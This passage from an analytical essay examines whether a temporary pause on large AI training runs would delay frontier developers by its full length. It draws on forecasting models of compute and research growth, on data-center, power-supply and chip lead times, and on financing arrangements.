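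Heninger offers some reasons, which he labels speculative, why there are few examples of technologies making up lost time after a ban. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, as happened with some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. Investors and students take a ban as a sign that a technology will not be the next major one, and they move to other fields. A ban also reduces demand for the technology's inputs. He concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate.

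The reasons fit long bans better than short ones. Few researchers would change careers over a pause that everyone expected to end in six months. The search could easily have missed an interruption that short, because many of the series include only new records or yearly figures. The search is decent evidence against the large jumps that Belrose describes after ten years or more, but much weaker evidence on whether a developer could recover one or two months of a six-month pause.

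In the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one commenter proposed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warship construction between the world wars, as an example. The US Navy's tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945, after the treaty had ended, and aircraft had improved enormously while it was in force. Heninger found that the tonnage data were not accurate to within a factor of two. Another commenter objected that the United States built the ships because it was at war and would have built many in any case. The war is enough to account for the growth, so the treaty's effect remains unknown.

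A reader on AI Impacts' site raises a better objection. Progress in many technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, so nothing accumulates during a pause, but AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models. If that is true, most of Heninger's graphs are poor comparisons, and the land speed record, which relied on engines from aviation, is a better one than he allows.

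### Whether the chips would keep coming

All of these calculations assume that a pause leaves the growth of chips and methods unchanged. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a LessWrong post from August 2023, disputes this. It argues that developers would want fewer chips, less research and less supporting infrastructure while large runs were on hold, so suppliers and investors would provide less of each. Many of these inputs also build on one another in sequence, so developers might need nearly as long to work through an overhang as they would have needed without a pause. The post cites the chip shortage at the time as a sign that manufacturers were cautious even in a boom, and would presumably be more cautious if their largest customers cut back.

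One commenter responded by estimating the gains over a three-year pause. Three new generations of chips, each four times better, would let a given budget buy 64 times as much computing. An equal gain from better methods would raise the total to about 4,000 times, and doubling budgets every year would raise it to about 32,000. This estimate is far too high by Epoch AI's rates, which imply gains over three years of about 2.5 times from hardware and 27 times from methods, or roughly 530 times in total with the same growth in budgets. Developers would also have made most of these gains without a pause. The estimate measures only how far the underlying trend would have moved, not whether developers could return to it.

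Other comments argue that demand for chips would continue during a pause, because people would still use existing models, which run on chips, and Nvidia also sells graphics cards for games. Existing commitments would keep chip research going for some years, and a pause would probably have to last at least five years before it discouraged people from entering the field. One commenter concluded that pausing only the largest training runs would leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem in place.

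More recent figures support them on this point. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and much of it belongs to or serves companies other than the leading developers. Frontier training runs account for only part of what the leading developers use. A six-month halt to those runs would remove a modest share of demand for a short time, and a buyer that expected to resume training in month seven would have good reason to keep its orders. The post considers a longer pause, and questions whether developers would keep raising their spending if it lasted ten years. Over that period the fall in demand could be large, and the chips that the catch-up model assumes might never be made.

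## The view that a pause would cost its full length or more

Developers can make up lost time only if research continues at close to its old pace while large runs are on hold. There are good reasons to doubt that it would, and these reasons support the view that a pause would delay frontier training by its full length.

Some methods become worth using only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that pretraining methods improve about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over two years, those rates compound to about 6.3-fold and 2.3-fold. The gap suggests that small experiments understate what some methods are worth. It doesn't prove that developers need large runs to discover the better methods, since someone might find a method on a small model and see most of its benefit later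 on a large one.

Experiments also use a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used far more compute for experiments than for final training runs in 2024. If better methods depend mainly on experiment compute, anything that slows the growth of a developer's compute stock makes its next training run smaller and leaves its researchers with fewer improvements to put into that run.

New models also help to build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that chatbots gave the company's staff short snippets of code between 2023 and 2025, and that later coding agents could write and edit whole files. A pause that delays one model therefore leaves researchers with older tools while they prepare the next one.

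For example, suppose a developer is about to start a four-month run, and the finished model will let researchers work 1.5 times as fast on the run after it, which is due to start in month twelve. A six-month pause stops the first run but not the research. Researchers get the new model six months late. Work that takes them a month with the old tools would have taken two thirds of a month with the new ones, so each month of waiting costs a third of a month, and the second run starts two months late. If the new model speeds up research by a factor s, a pause of P months delays the second run by

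**P × (1 − 1/s).**

With s at 4, the loss is four and a half months of the six. However large s becomes, the loss never exceeds P.

More generally, a pause of P months delays a developer by at most P months if it ends the pause with the same staff, chips, data and methods as it had at the start, because it can then carry out its old plan P months late. The delay can be longer only if the developer ends the pause in a worse position than it started. For example, researchers might have left, suppliers might have given its chips to someone else, or its money and chips might be growing more slowly than before. A delay of the full length therefore requires research to stop during the pause or to depend heavily on the missing training run, and a longer delay also requires some lasting damage.

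### Slower growth in compute

Three calculations estimate how strongly AI progress depends on compute. The most formal, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), uses the time horizon measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. An AI agent has a two-hour time horizon if it completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled human two hours. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of AI agents doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew exponentially.

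Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, A. They also assume that experiment compute E is the only input to better methods, and that ideas get harder to find as methods improve:

**Y = F(A × C)**

**growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β**

Here λ measures how much experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. For methods to keep improving at a steady rate, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, which means that A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If experiment compute and training compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is then

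**γ × (1 + λ/β) × the growth rate of compute,**

where γ is how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when methods stay the same. Since both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been roughly constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon, which would then double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

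To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same methods but differ in size and training compute. If it is constant, the horizon should rise with compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. One shared slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups of data points, and 95 percent after a correction for models that had too much or too little data for their size. The estimated γ is about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37 percent.

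This is reasonable support for one part of the argument. It covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but only two model families, and the line flattens somewhat at the top. The researchers also inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and measured only the Llama models directly, with less care than METR usually takes. More importantly, the check doesn't show where better methods come from, because it holds methods fixed. The claim that they come from experiment compute alone is an assumption, and it excludes any acceleration from AI systems doing the research.

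Whitfill and colleagues relax this assumption by adding human researchers to the equation. In this version, halving compute growth while staff numbers keep growing as before reduces horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The result barely changes because compute still contributes through both experiments and the training run itself.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget up to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. An agent with a one-month horizon then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the agent has to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of half, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place in the slow years. The result is also sensitive to the flattening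 in the Llama and Qwen data. If γ falls as compute grows, the delay to a one-week horizon increases from two years to seven.

Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, and it is a budget forecast from 2025 that doesn't describe a pause, but it shows how a delay can be longer than the interruption that caused it. Suppose compute stops growing for six months in 2027 and, from 2028, can grow only half as fast as before. The developer has missed six months of fast growth and needs a year of slow growth to replace it, so the later milestones arrive a year late.

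### A tenfold cut and a freeze

The other two calculations start from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as Automated Coder (the full automation of coding) and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). One calculation, from 2026, estimates how much slower progress would be if a company permanently lost nine tenths of its research compute. It assumes the company cuts experiments, AI systems doing research and final training runs by the same proportion.

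The calculation treats all of a company's training as one long run. If T is the computation the company spends on training each year and S is the efficiency of its software, its model's ability Q, measured in effective training compute, accumulates at the rate

**dQ/dt = S × T.**

Better software makes only future computation more valuable. As in Whitfill and colleagues' equation, software improves at a rate equal to research effort divided by S^β, where S is the level of software, so each gain makes the next one harder.

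Right after the cut, T is a tenth of what it was, and progress slows tenfold. It then recovers part of the way as software improves. Once it has settled, let N be the factor by which the company is slower than it would have been at the same level of ability. It trains with a tenth of the compute but is only N times slower, so its software must be 10/N times better. It has therefore used up more of the easy improvements, which slows its research by a further factor of (10/N)^β, on top of the loss f from having fewer experiments and AI researchers. This gives N = f × (10/N)^β, or

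**N = (f × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β)).**

If f is 2.5, for example, progress is five times slower when β is 1 and about 6.3 times slower when β is 2. When β is very large, better software can hardly compensate, and the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten.

In simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, cutting developers to a tenth of their chips slows AI progress by a median factor of about six, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. The factor is closer to five if the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder milestone, when AI systems do less of the research. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The simulations assume a single long training run, which probably makes the estimated slowdown too small, because real developers sometimes have to start again from scratch, and that takes much longer with a tenth of the chips.

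In the remaining calculation, one of the developers of the AI Futures Model removed no chips but stopped the growth of experiment and training compute. With one set of parameters, the unmodified model puts Automated Coder in 2030 and superintelligence about 16 months later. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, Automated Coder arrives in 2039, twelve years after the freeze begins instead of three, and superintelligence takes well over five more years. If the freeze begins at the start of 2029, Automated Coder arrives in March 2031, only about a year late, but superintelligence still takes another four years.

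The model's main input is an estimate, based on interviews and surveys of researchers rather than measurement, that ten times more experiment compute produces about 2.5 times more research effort. Research effort therefore scales with compute to the power 0.4, and a survey for the AI 2027 scenario implied a similar exponent of 0.43. In the model, experiment compute grows about threefold a year now and twofold a year by 2030, which multiplies research effort by about 1.3 to 1.55 a year. Staff growth multiplies it by perhaps another 1.1 to 1.2. Compute then accounts for roughly 70 percent of the growth in research effort, and the other 30 percent would continue during a freeze.

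Software progress falls gradually to 30 percent of its old rate. On the first day of the freeze, researchers have as many chips as they would have had anyway, and the shortfall grows as new chips fail to arrive. Over the first twelve years, software progress averages perhaps half its normal rate. Training compute, whose growth supplied about half of total progress, has also stopped growing, so overall progress averages about a quarter of its normal rate.

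### What the models imply for a pause of months

All three calculations describe a lasting change in compute or in its growth. A short ban on large training runs would probably cause neither unless it also capped research compute, so a sixfold slowdown does not imply a long delay after every pause.

If a pause does not slow the growth of compute, Whitfill and colleagues' equations predict a full recovery. In their model, the time horizon depends on how much compute a developer has and how good its methods are. Experiments continue during the pause, so methods improve as they would have without it, and when the ban ends the developer can train with all the chips it would otherwise have had. The next training run does not depend on the one that was missed. The model supports a delay of the full six months only if compute stops growing for six months and then resumes growing at the old rate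 from the lower level.

The equations are also a poor guide to timing over a few months, because they describe where progress settles in the long run. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods take some months to adjust to a change in compute, but the equations leave out this delay, as well as the time between obtaining chips and having a finished model. These omissions are harmless in a forecast for 2033, but they cover most of what happens during a six-month pause.

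The freeze in the AI Futures Model gives some idea of the scale. If experiment compute stopped growing for six months, a developer would then have about 58 percent of the experiment chips it would otherwise have had. Based on the estimate that ten times more compute yields 2.5 times more effort, its research would by then be about 20 percent slower than planned, and the shortfall over the six months would total less than three weeks' work. The loss would continue to grow if compute stayed below its old path. But a pause on training alone wouldn't normally cause a loss this large, because the developer would keep receiving new chips.

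The equation from the tenfold cut can also describe a complete stop in training. Suppose that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is roughly the rate that calculation assumes for today, that the number of chips stays constant, and that training stops for six months and then resumes at its old level. The delay in reaching a given ability then depends on what happens to research in the meantime:

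| Research during the six-month stop | Delay at month 6 | Delay at month 12 | Delay at month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 6 months | 1.3 months | 0.1 months |
| Continues at half speed | 6 months | 3.8 months | 3.1 months |
| Stops | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

The developer in the first row recovers quickly because half a year of training with the old software soon becomes a small part of the total. The equation is too optimistic for a developer that has to start a separate run from scratch, which takes months however good the software is. It also assumes software can improve without lessons from large runs. Even so, it helps explain the disagreement. Almost all of the permanent delay comes from lost research, so a pause delays the developer by its full length only if it stops research as well as training.

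### Whether a missing model slows the research

The three calculations provide little information about how much the lack of a new model would hurt research, but several figures that developers published in 2026 suggest the harm could be considerable. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model reports that staff estimated their own productivity gain from AI at roughly fourfold. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI announced in July that the share of its research compute that it uses to run coding models for its staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

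These numbers are hard to convert into months. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without finding eight times as many improvements, and a 100-fold increase in a share is hard to interpret without the starting share, which may have been tiny. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. By their definition, acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. That requires

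**(return to research) × (effect of ability on research) × (effect of methods on ability) > 1.**

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of methods have both been growing about threefold a year. They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Improving the efficiency of methods by a factor of e, about 2.7, raises the index by about 6.5 points. The loop in which AI speeds up AI research therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes that research at least 15 percent more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. From what developers have reported about their engineers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain per point has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.6, below the 1 needed for the loop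 to sustain itself, though they think the loop is getting stronger.

The same condition determines whether a developer recovers from a setback in methods. When the product is below 1, a developer with worse methods improves them proportionally faster than it would with better ones, because more of the easy improvements remain. If a pause sets its methods back by 20 percent, the gap shrinks afterwards. When the product is above 1, the gap widens, because the weaker tools slow research more than the easier improvements speed it up. An estimate of 0.6 therefore suggests partial recovery, at least for now.

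The lack of a new model could still slow research. Cunningham and colleagues' inputs, with training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, imply that the index rises by some 17 points a year. If a six-month pause prevented all of that improvement and each point speeds up research by 9 percent, research would be running at less than half its planned speed by the end. Over the six months, the developer would do about a third less research than planned. If it was still preparing its next run when the pause ended, that run would start about two months late.

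This estimate is probably too high for a ban on large pretraining runs alone. Developers could still improve their existing models with RL training, and would keep the help they already get from AI. The 9 percent also rests on reports about engineers, whose work is only one part of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Agents do contribute to frontier research on their own, but so far they have mostly made the easier advances, and people still have to make the harder ones.

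METR has tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took them about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models a highly optimized version and let each spend up to $10,000. The Decoder reported that the models' contributions were small. This is a hard test and not very close to frontier research, but it is evidence against assuming that a company's discoveries speed up whenever its engineers do.

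The case for a long delay also combines two effects, a late model and slower growth in compute, and counting both at full strength counts part of the same delay twice. If experiment compute limits progress, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, better AI researchers mostly wait for chips, and a late model delays progress little. If AI researchers can achieve a great deal with the same chips, a late model delays progress much more, but slower growth in compute matters less. Davidson describes this trade-off in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) with a formula in which software progress has a maximum speed when compute is fixed, however many AI researchers a company adds and however clever they are. In the AI Futures Model, more coding labor alone can increase research effort at most 15-fold.

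The balance could shift as AI systems take over more of the work. Forethought, a research group, considers whether AI that had fully automated AI research could improve itself dramatically within months on a fixed number of chips. It identifies two main obstacles, the months needed to train each new generation and the limit on experiments, but finds plausible ways around both. A ban on training would make the first obstacle much larger while it lasted. Cunningham and Whitfill, who both worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discuss that paper in an informal note on METR's website (2026). They don't find the evidence for such bottlenecks overwhelming, and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. If the feedback did pass the threshold, a developer that fell behind during a pause would no longer automatically catch up in methods. Its delay would still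 be no longer than the pause, unless it had also lost staff or chips, but the difference in ability on any given date could become very large.

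## How long chips, power and buildings take

Whitfill and colleagues' equations predict a full recovery from a pause if the developer's compute stock keeps growing during the pause. That growth depends mostly on chips, buildings and power that the developer or its landlord ordered months or years earlier.

### From renting chips to building factories

Epoch AI estimated these lead times in an article with figures up to mid-2025. The middle column shows how much a developer has invested in compute by the time each step becomes its main constraint, not the price of the step itself.

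| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

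Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months at a time, and Google Cloud requires between six hours' and three days' notice. A cluster of that size can deliver about 10²⁴ FLOP in a training run, roughly a twentieth of the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, so these rentals are too small for a frontier run.

Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. Meta waited six months for 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips when it expanded its AI Research SuperCluster, and analysts reported waits of tens of weeks for the newer H100. At that rate, a developer could order chips on the first day of a six-month pause and receive them near its end.

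Hundreds of thousands of chips usually need a new building, which takes one to two years. A larger site, drawing more than a gigawatt (GW) of power and perhaps holding over a million chips, takes two to three years according to Epoch AI's table. Epoch AI's text gives one to three years for the building alone and leans towards the low end, because builders open such sites in phases and work on several buildings at once. The power plant may well take longer. Large American plants have historically taken two to six years, but Epoch AI chose two to three because it assumed that demand from AI companies would overcome some of the usual obstacles.

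At the top of the table, the developer depends on decisions by chip manufacturers. Upgrading an existing factory means waiting 12 to 18 months for equipment, most of it from the Dutch company ASML, then installing it and reducing the share of faulty chips. A new factory takes four to five years. Construction in the United States averaged about two and a half years between 2010 and 2020, and permits can add several more. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips, made one to two million H100s in 2024, but a $300 billion investment might require tens or hundreds of millions of chips.

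### A year for every tenfold increase

Investment rises about ten-thousandfold from the first row of the table to the last, and the lead time grows by four to five years. Epoch AI therefore estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had compute worth over $15 billion and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion dollars' worth in a little over five years, around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that the longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

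Adding one year for each tenfold increase would move the date only to about 2032. The rest of the delay comes from an assumption that investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because nobody knows whether it would earn back its cost. Instead, they pay for a smaller expansion, wait until the resulting models are on sale, and then decide whether to fund the next one. Because each stage takes longer to build, investors learn the results later, and the delays accumulate.

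Epoch AI is unsure of its own estimate. It puts the added lead time at a year in one place and eight months in another, and says it could be only four months. It notes that developers could apply for permits before they have the money, and that a government that treated AI as a national emergency could speed up construction. The estimate also covers a developer's whole compute stock, so training runs could keep growing at the old rate for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of the chips.

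xAI completed Colossus, its cluster of over 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis, in 122 days, when one to two years would have been typical. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck from an investment firm, quotes xAI's claim that others had told it to expect 24 months. The deck also notes that xAI put the cluster in a former Electrolux factory. Because xAI didn't have to build a shell, the 122 days cover only the fitting out and aren't directly comparable with the time needed to build on an empty site.

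Later figures are stronger evidence against the forecast than Colossus is. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That growth exceeds the 2.2-fold rate from which Epoch AI expected a slowdown. Investors have also been less inclined to wait for results than the forecast assumed. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction program. It raised nearly that much in debt without waiting to see what each stage earned. The individual lead times may still be about right, but developers can order several stages at once.

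### Build times at the largest sites

By late 2026, three sites had close to a gigawatt of IT power, which is the electricity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling. Epoch AI dates their construction from satellite images, permits and company statements.

| Site and main users | Land clearing began | First large block running | Latest estimate | Months from clearing to latest estimate |
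|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis (xAI, Anthropic) | Feb 2025 | 239 MW, Oct 2025 | 946 MW, June 2026 | 15 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Anthropic) | Feb 2024 | 398 MW, June 2025 | 1,037 MW, Oct 2026 | 32 |
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 103 MW, Sept 2025 | 824 MW, Nov 2026 | 29 |

All three sites cost more than $30 billion. The range of 15 to 32 months is close to the two to three years in the lead-time table, but the developers could use the first buildings before the last was finished. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the first seven buildings opened after about 16 months with the equivalent of 300,000 H100 chips, three times as many as the original Colossus. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the first cluster there took only eight months. xAI again started next to an existing building, and it installed gas turbines just across the state line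 in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

These dates are approximate. When Epoch AI can't tell whether a building is in use, it assumes the building opens 150 days after its roof is finished, if cooling and power are in place. The dates for the final buildings at New Carlisle and Abilene are estimates of this kind, although Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* quotes Oracle, which owns the chips, as saying it had delivered six of the eight buildings by September 10. The choice of starting date matters even more. Amazon counts from September 2024 at New Carlisle and says that seven buildings were running within seven months, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). Epoch AI counts from seven months earlier, when land clearing began.

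Epoch AI found that construction across its wider set of sites took between just over a year and about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Some projects have sped up. The lead-time article forecast Meta's Hyperion site for late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecasts that the site's first phase will open in January 2028. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

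Suppose a six-month ban on large training runs began on January 1, 2027. Epoch AI projects that by the end of that February, Colossus 2 will add the equivalent of about 710,000 H100 chips and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin another 440,000. Together that is about two thirds of all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The owners started building both sites in 2025 or earlier, and a ban on training would give them no reason to stop construction.

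Google's Goodnight site should grow from the equivalent of 250,000 H100s to two million by October 2027, three months after the pause would have ended. A training run that needed the full site would start on time unless the research fell behind. A rule that also stopped construction would delay the run by the full six months, because builders would resume in July with nine months of work left.

### Waiting for power and memory

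Builders can finish a data center before it has electricity. The building shell takes 18 to 24 months in most of the United States, while the average wait for power is four years, according to a property-industry estimate in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). New transmission lines and grid connections are slow for the same reasons as other large public works. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes utilities that can need years to meet the demand.

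Many developers therefore want to generate power on site, usually with gas turbines, but the manufacturers can't keep up. The average wait for a turbine grew from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited in The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. By November 2026 a Wood Mackenzie analyst put the American average at six years, and buyers were negotiating for delivery in 2030 or 2031, according to cash.ch's *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI*. The 2025 and 2026 averages are well above the two to three years that Epoch AI allowed for a large power plant.

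Ansaldo Energia, an Italian manufacturer, is returning to the American gas turbine market. Patel (2026) reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that the company's three larger competitors are expanding production. Wood Mackenzie forecast in February that waits for turbines would begin to shorten by 2027, but analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expect global production capacity to reach only 111 GW a year by 2030, against demand of 129 GW.

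Smaller turbines take 18 to 36 months, and some developers install more than a hundred at one site. Others buy used machines or turbines based on aircraft engines. Crusoe, the company that built the Abilene site, put up a 360 MW gas plant there in 13 months, according to Cleanview, which tracked the work by satellite. The 13 months don't include the time Crusoe waited for the turbines. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas generators of its own.

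Because of these waits, a short pause has less effect on construction. A developer that ordered a turbine in 2026 for delivery in 2031 keeps its place in the queue while its training runs are on hold, and a six-month pause is a tenth of the wait. Canceling the order would be a much bigger decision, because a developer that changed its mind a year later would probably go to the back of the queue.

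There is less evidence on memory. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory to hold a model's parameters while they work, so a memory shortage can delay new computers even when there are enough processors. TechRadar reports that demand from data centers has sharply raised the prices of both processors and memory, and that new factories and supply chains should ease the shortage by late 2027 or early 2028. A six-month pause in early 2027 would fall entirely within the shortage. Memory makers would keep filling their existing orders, so some developers would be waiting for memory during at least part of the pause.

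### Growing without building

A developer can also take over computers that already exist. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier teams at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest served other AI companies, recommendation systems, image generators and many other uses.

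In 2026, for example, Anthropic rented all of the original Colossus, which had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Its spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. No construction project started in January could have produced that increase by June. A developer with enough money can therefore get chips much sooner than the table suggests, so a pause might delay its training run even if the pause was expected to end before its next cluster was ready.

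A paused developer might lease out its chips in the same market, as xAI, now part of SpaceX, did when it leased Colossus 1 to a competitor. If the lease outlasted the pause, the developer would have fewer chips when it was free to train again.

Taking over capacity is becoming harder. Supply was already tight in 2026, and the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 percent by May. There is also less left to take over each year. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. They would hold about 80 percent within five years, and could then grow only as fast as manufacturers and builders could supply them.

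### What a pause would do to new orders

Work already under way would continue, so a pause could affect the supply of compute mainly through orders not yet placed. Suppose that in January 2027 a developer is about to order a site that takes two years to build. If it knows that a pause will last from January to June 2027, it has little reason to wait, because the site will open eighteen months after the pause ends. If the pause has no end date, the developer might hold back the order until it knows more. If it waits a year, the site would open in January 2030 instead of January 2029.

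Meanwhile, the sites the developer ordered in 2025 and 2026 would keep opening, and its compute stock would grow as planned until the end of 2028. The first training run after the pause would therefore have all the chips the developer had expected. The shortage would appear only in later runs, which the pause had not directly affected. This makes the delay from lost orders easy to overlook, and it could last longer than the delay to the first run.

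Developers already find it hard to decide how much capacity to order, because they often have to buy it before they know how many customers will want it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that buying too much erodes their margins, while buying too little drives customers to competitors. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, says that small changes in growth rates compound until, one to two years ahead, "the range of outcomes starts to be really, really wide", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026). An open-ended pause would widen the range further, because developers would have to guess how long customers would keep paying for models that had stopped improving.

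The chips would be easier to postpone than the building, because builders install most of the computing hardware near the end. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of server power costs roughly $44 billion, including about $30 billion for computing hardware. An owner worried about a long pause could finish the building, keep its power connection and wait to install the chips.

The evidence on whether investors would cancel is indirect, but the contracts make it hard to leave quickly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers that the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. Fluidstack's first lease at one of them, Lake Mariner, runs for ten years. The rent is due whether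 the chips are used for training, used to serve customers or left idle.

If a pause hurt Anthropic so badly that it stopped paying, most of the equipment would still exist. Broadcom, which benefits when Google sells more of these chips, has agreed to support $30 billion of the debt and could take over the lease or arrange a sale. Google has given similar support for Fluidstack's rent. Somebody else could then use the chips, so the world's stock of compute would hardly change. It is less certain what would happen to equipment not yet delivered, since lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

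Lenders charge for the risk. They wanted 8.5 percent interest on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not support and 5.75 percent on most of the rest, though part of the gap exists because the lenders of the unsupported money are also repaid last. Much of this financing was arranged in early 2026, before OpenAI's pause in July, so the rates are a poor guide to what lenders would ask for after a long stop in training.

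OpenAI withdrew from a planned expansion at Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* cites this as proof that plans can change even after construction begins. Epoch AI's list of sites now shows Microsoft as the owner and user of an expansion at Abilene, due to reach the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips in November 2027. This happened in a booming market, with no pause in force. If every frontier developer wanted to leave at once, it would be harder to find a replacement for each site.

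Many data center projects fail without any pause. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects only half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW to be completed, and only half of those to reach their planned capacity. Its estimate that a quarter of the planned power will be in use is probably too low, because it leaves out the power used by sites that open below their planned capacity. Still, a wave of cancellations after a pause would be weak evidence that the pause had caused them, particularly at sites where construction had not started.

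The largest buyers are also becoming more dependent on outside money. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course, from the third quarter of 2026, to spend more on investment than their businesses brought in. Companies that pay for construction out of profits can choose to keep building through a bad year. If they have to borrow for part of it, a long pause could reduce their orders as soon as lenders lose confidence, even if the companies still want the chips.

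## How long data, experiments and engineering take

New chips bring the next training run closer only if the developer has a model ready to train on them. OpenAI's work on GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, gives some idea of how long it takes to get a model ready. Three members of the team talked about that work in a recording OpenAI published in April 2025.

### The year before GPT-4.5

The GPT-4.5 team knew that a large new cluster was coming and began work about a year before the training run. "We started this project basically two years ago or so," one member said, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-written notes on a recording of the team. Epoch AI estimates that the run probably lasted from May to September 2024, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

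These dates are consistent and put the start of the project in the spring of 2023, within weeks of the open letter. When Altman told senators in May 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, his staff had probably already begun preparing a large model. The "next frontier model" in OpenAI's notice of May 2024 was most likely GPT-4.5.

OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 with the software it had used for GPT-4, because no single cluster had enough chips and the run had to span several. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, explains this in *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations. Researchers and systems engineers began designing the model and the computing system together six to nine months before the run. If the connections between chips are slow, for instance, researchers can design the model so that less data has to travel across them. A developer therefore can't fully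 settle a model's design until it knows which cluster it will use, so a delay in construction can also delay some of the research.

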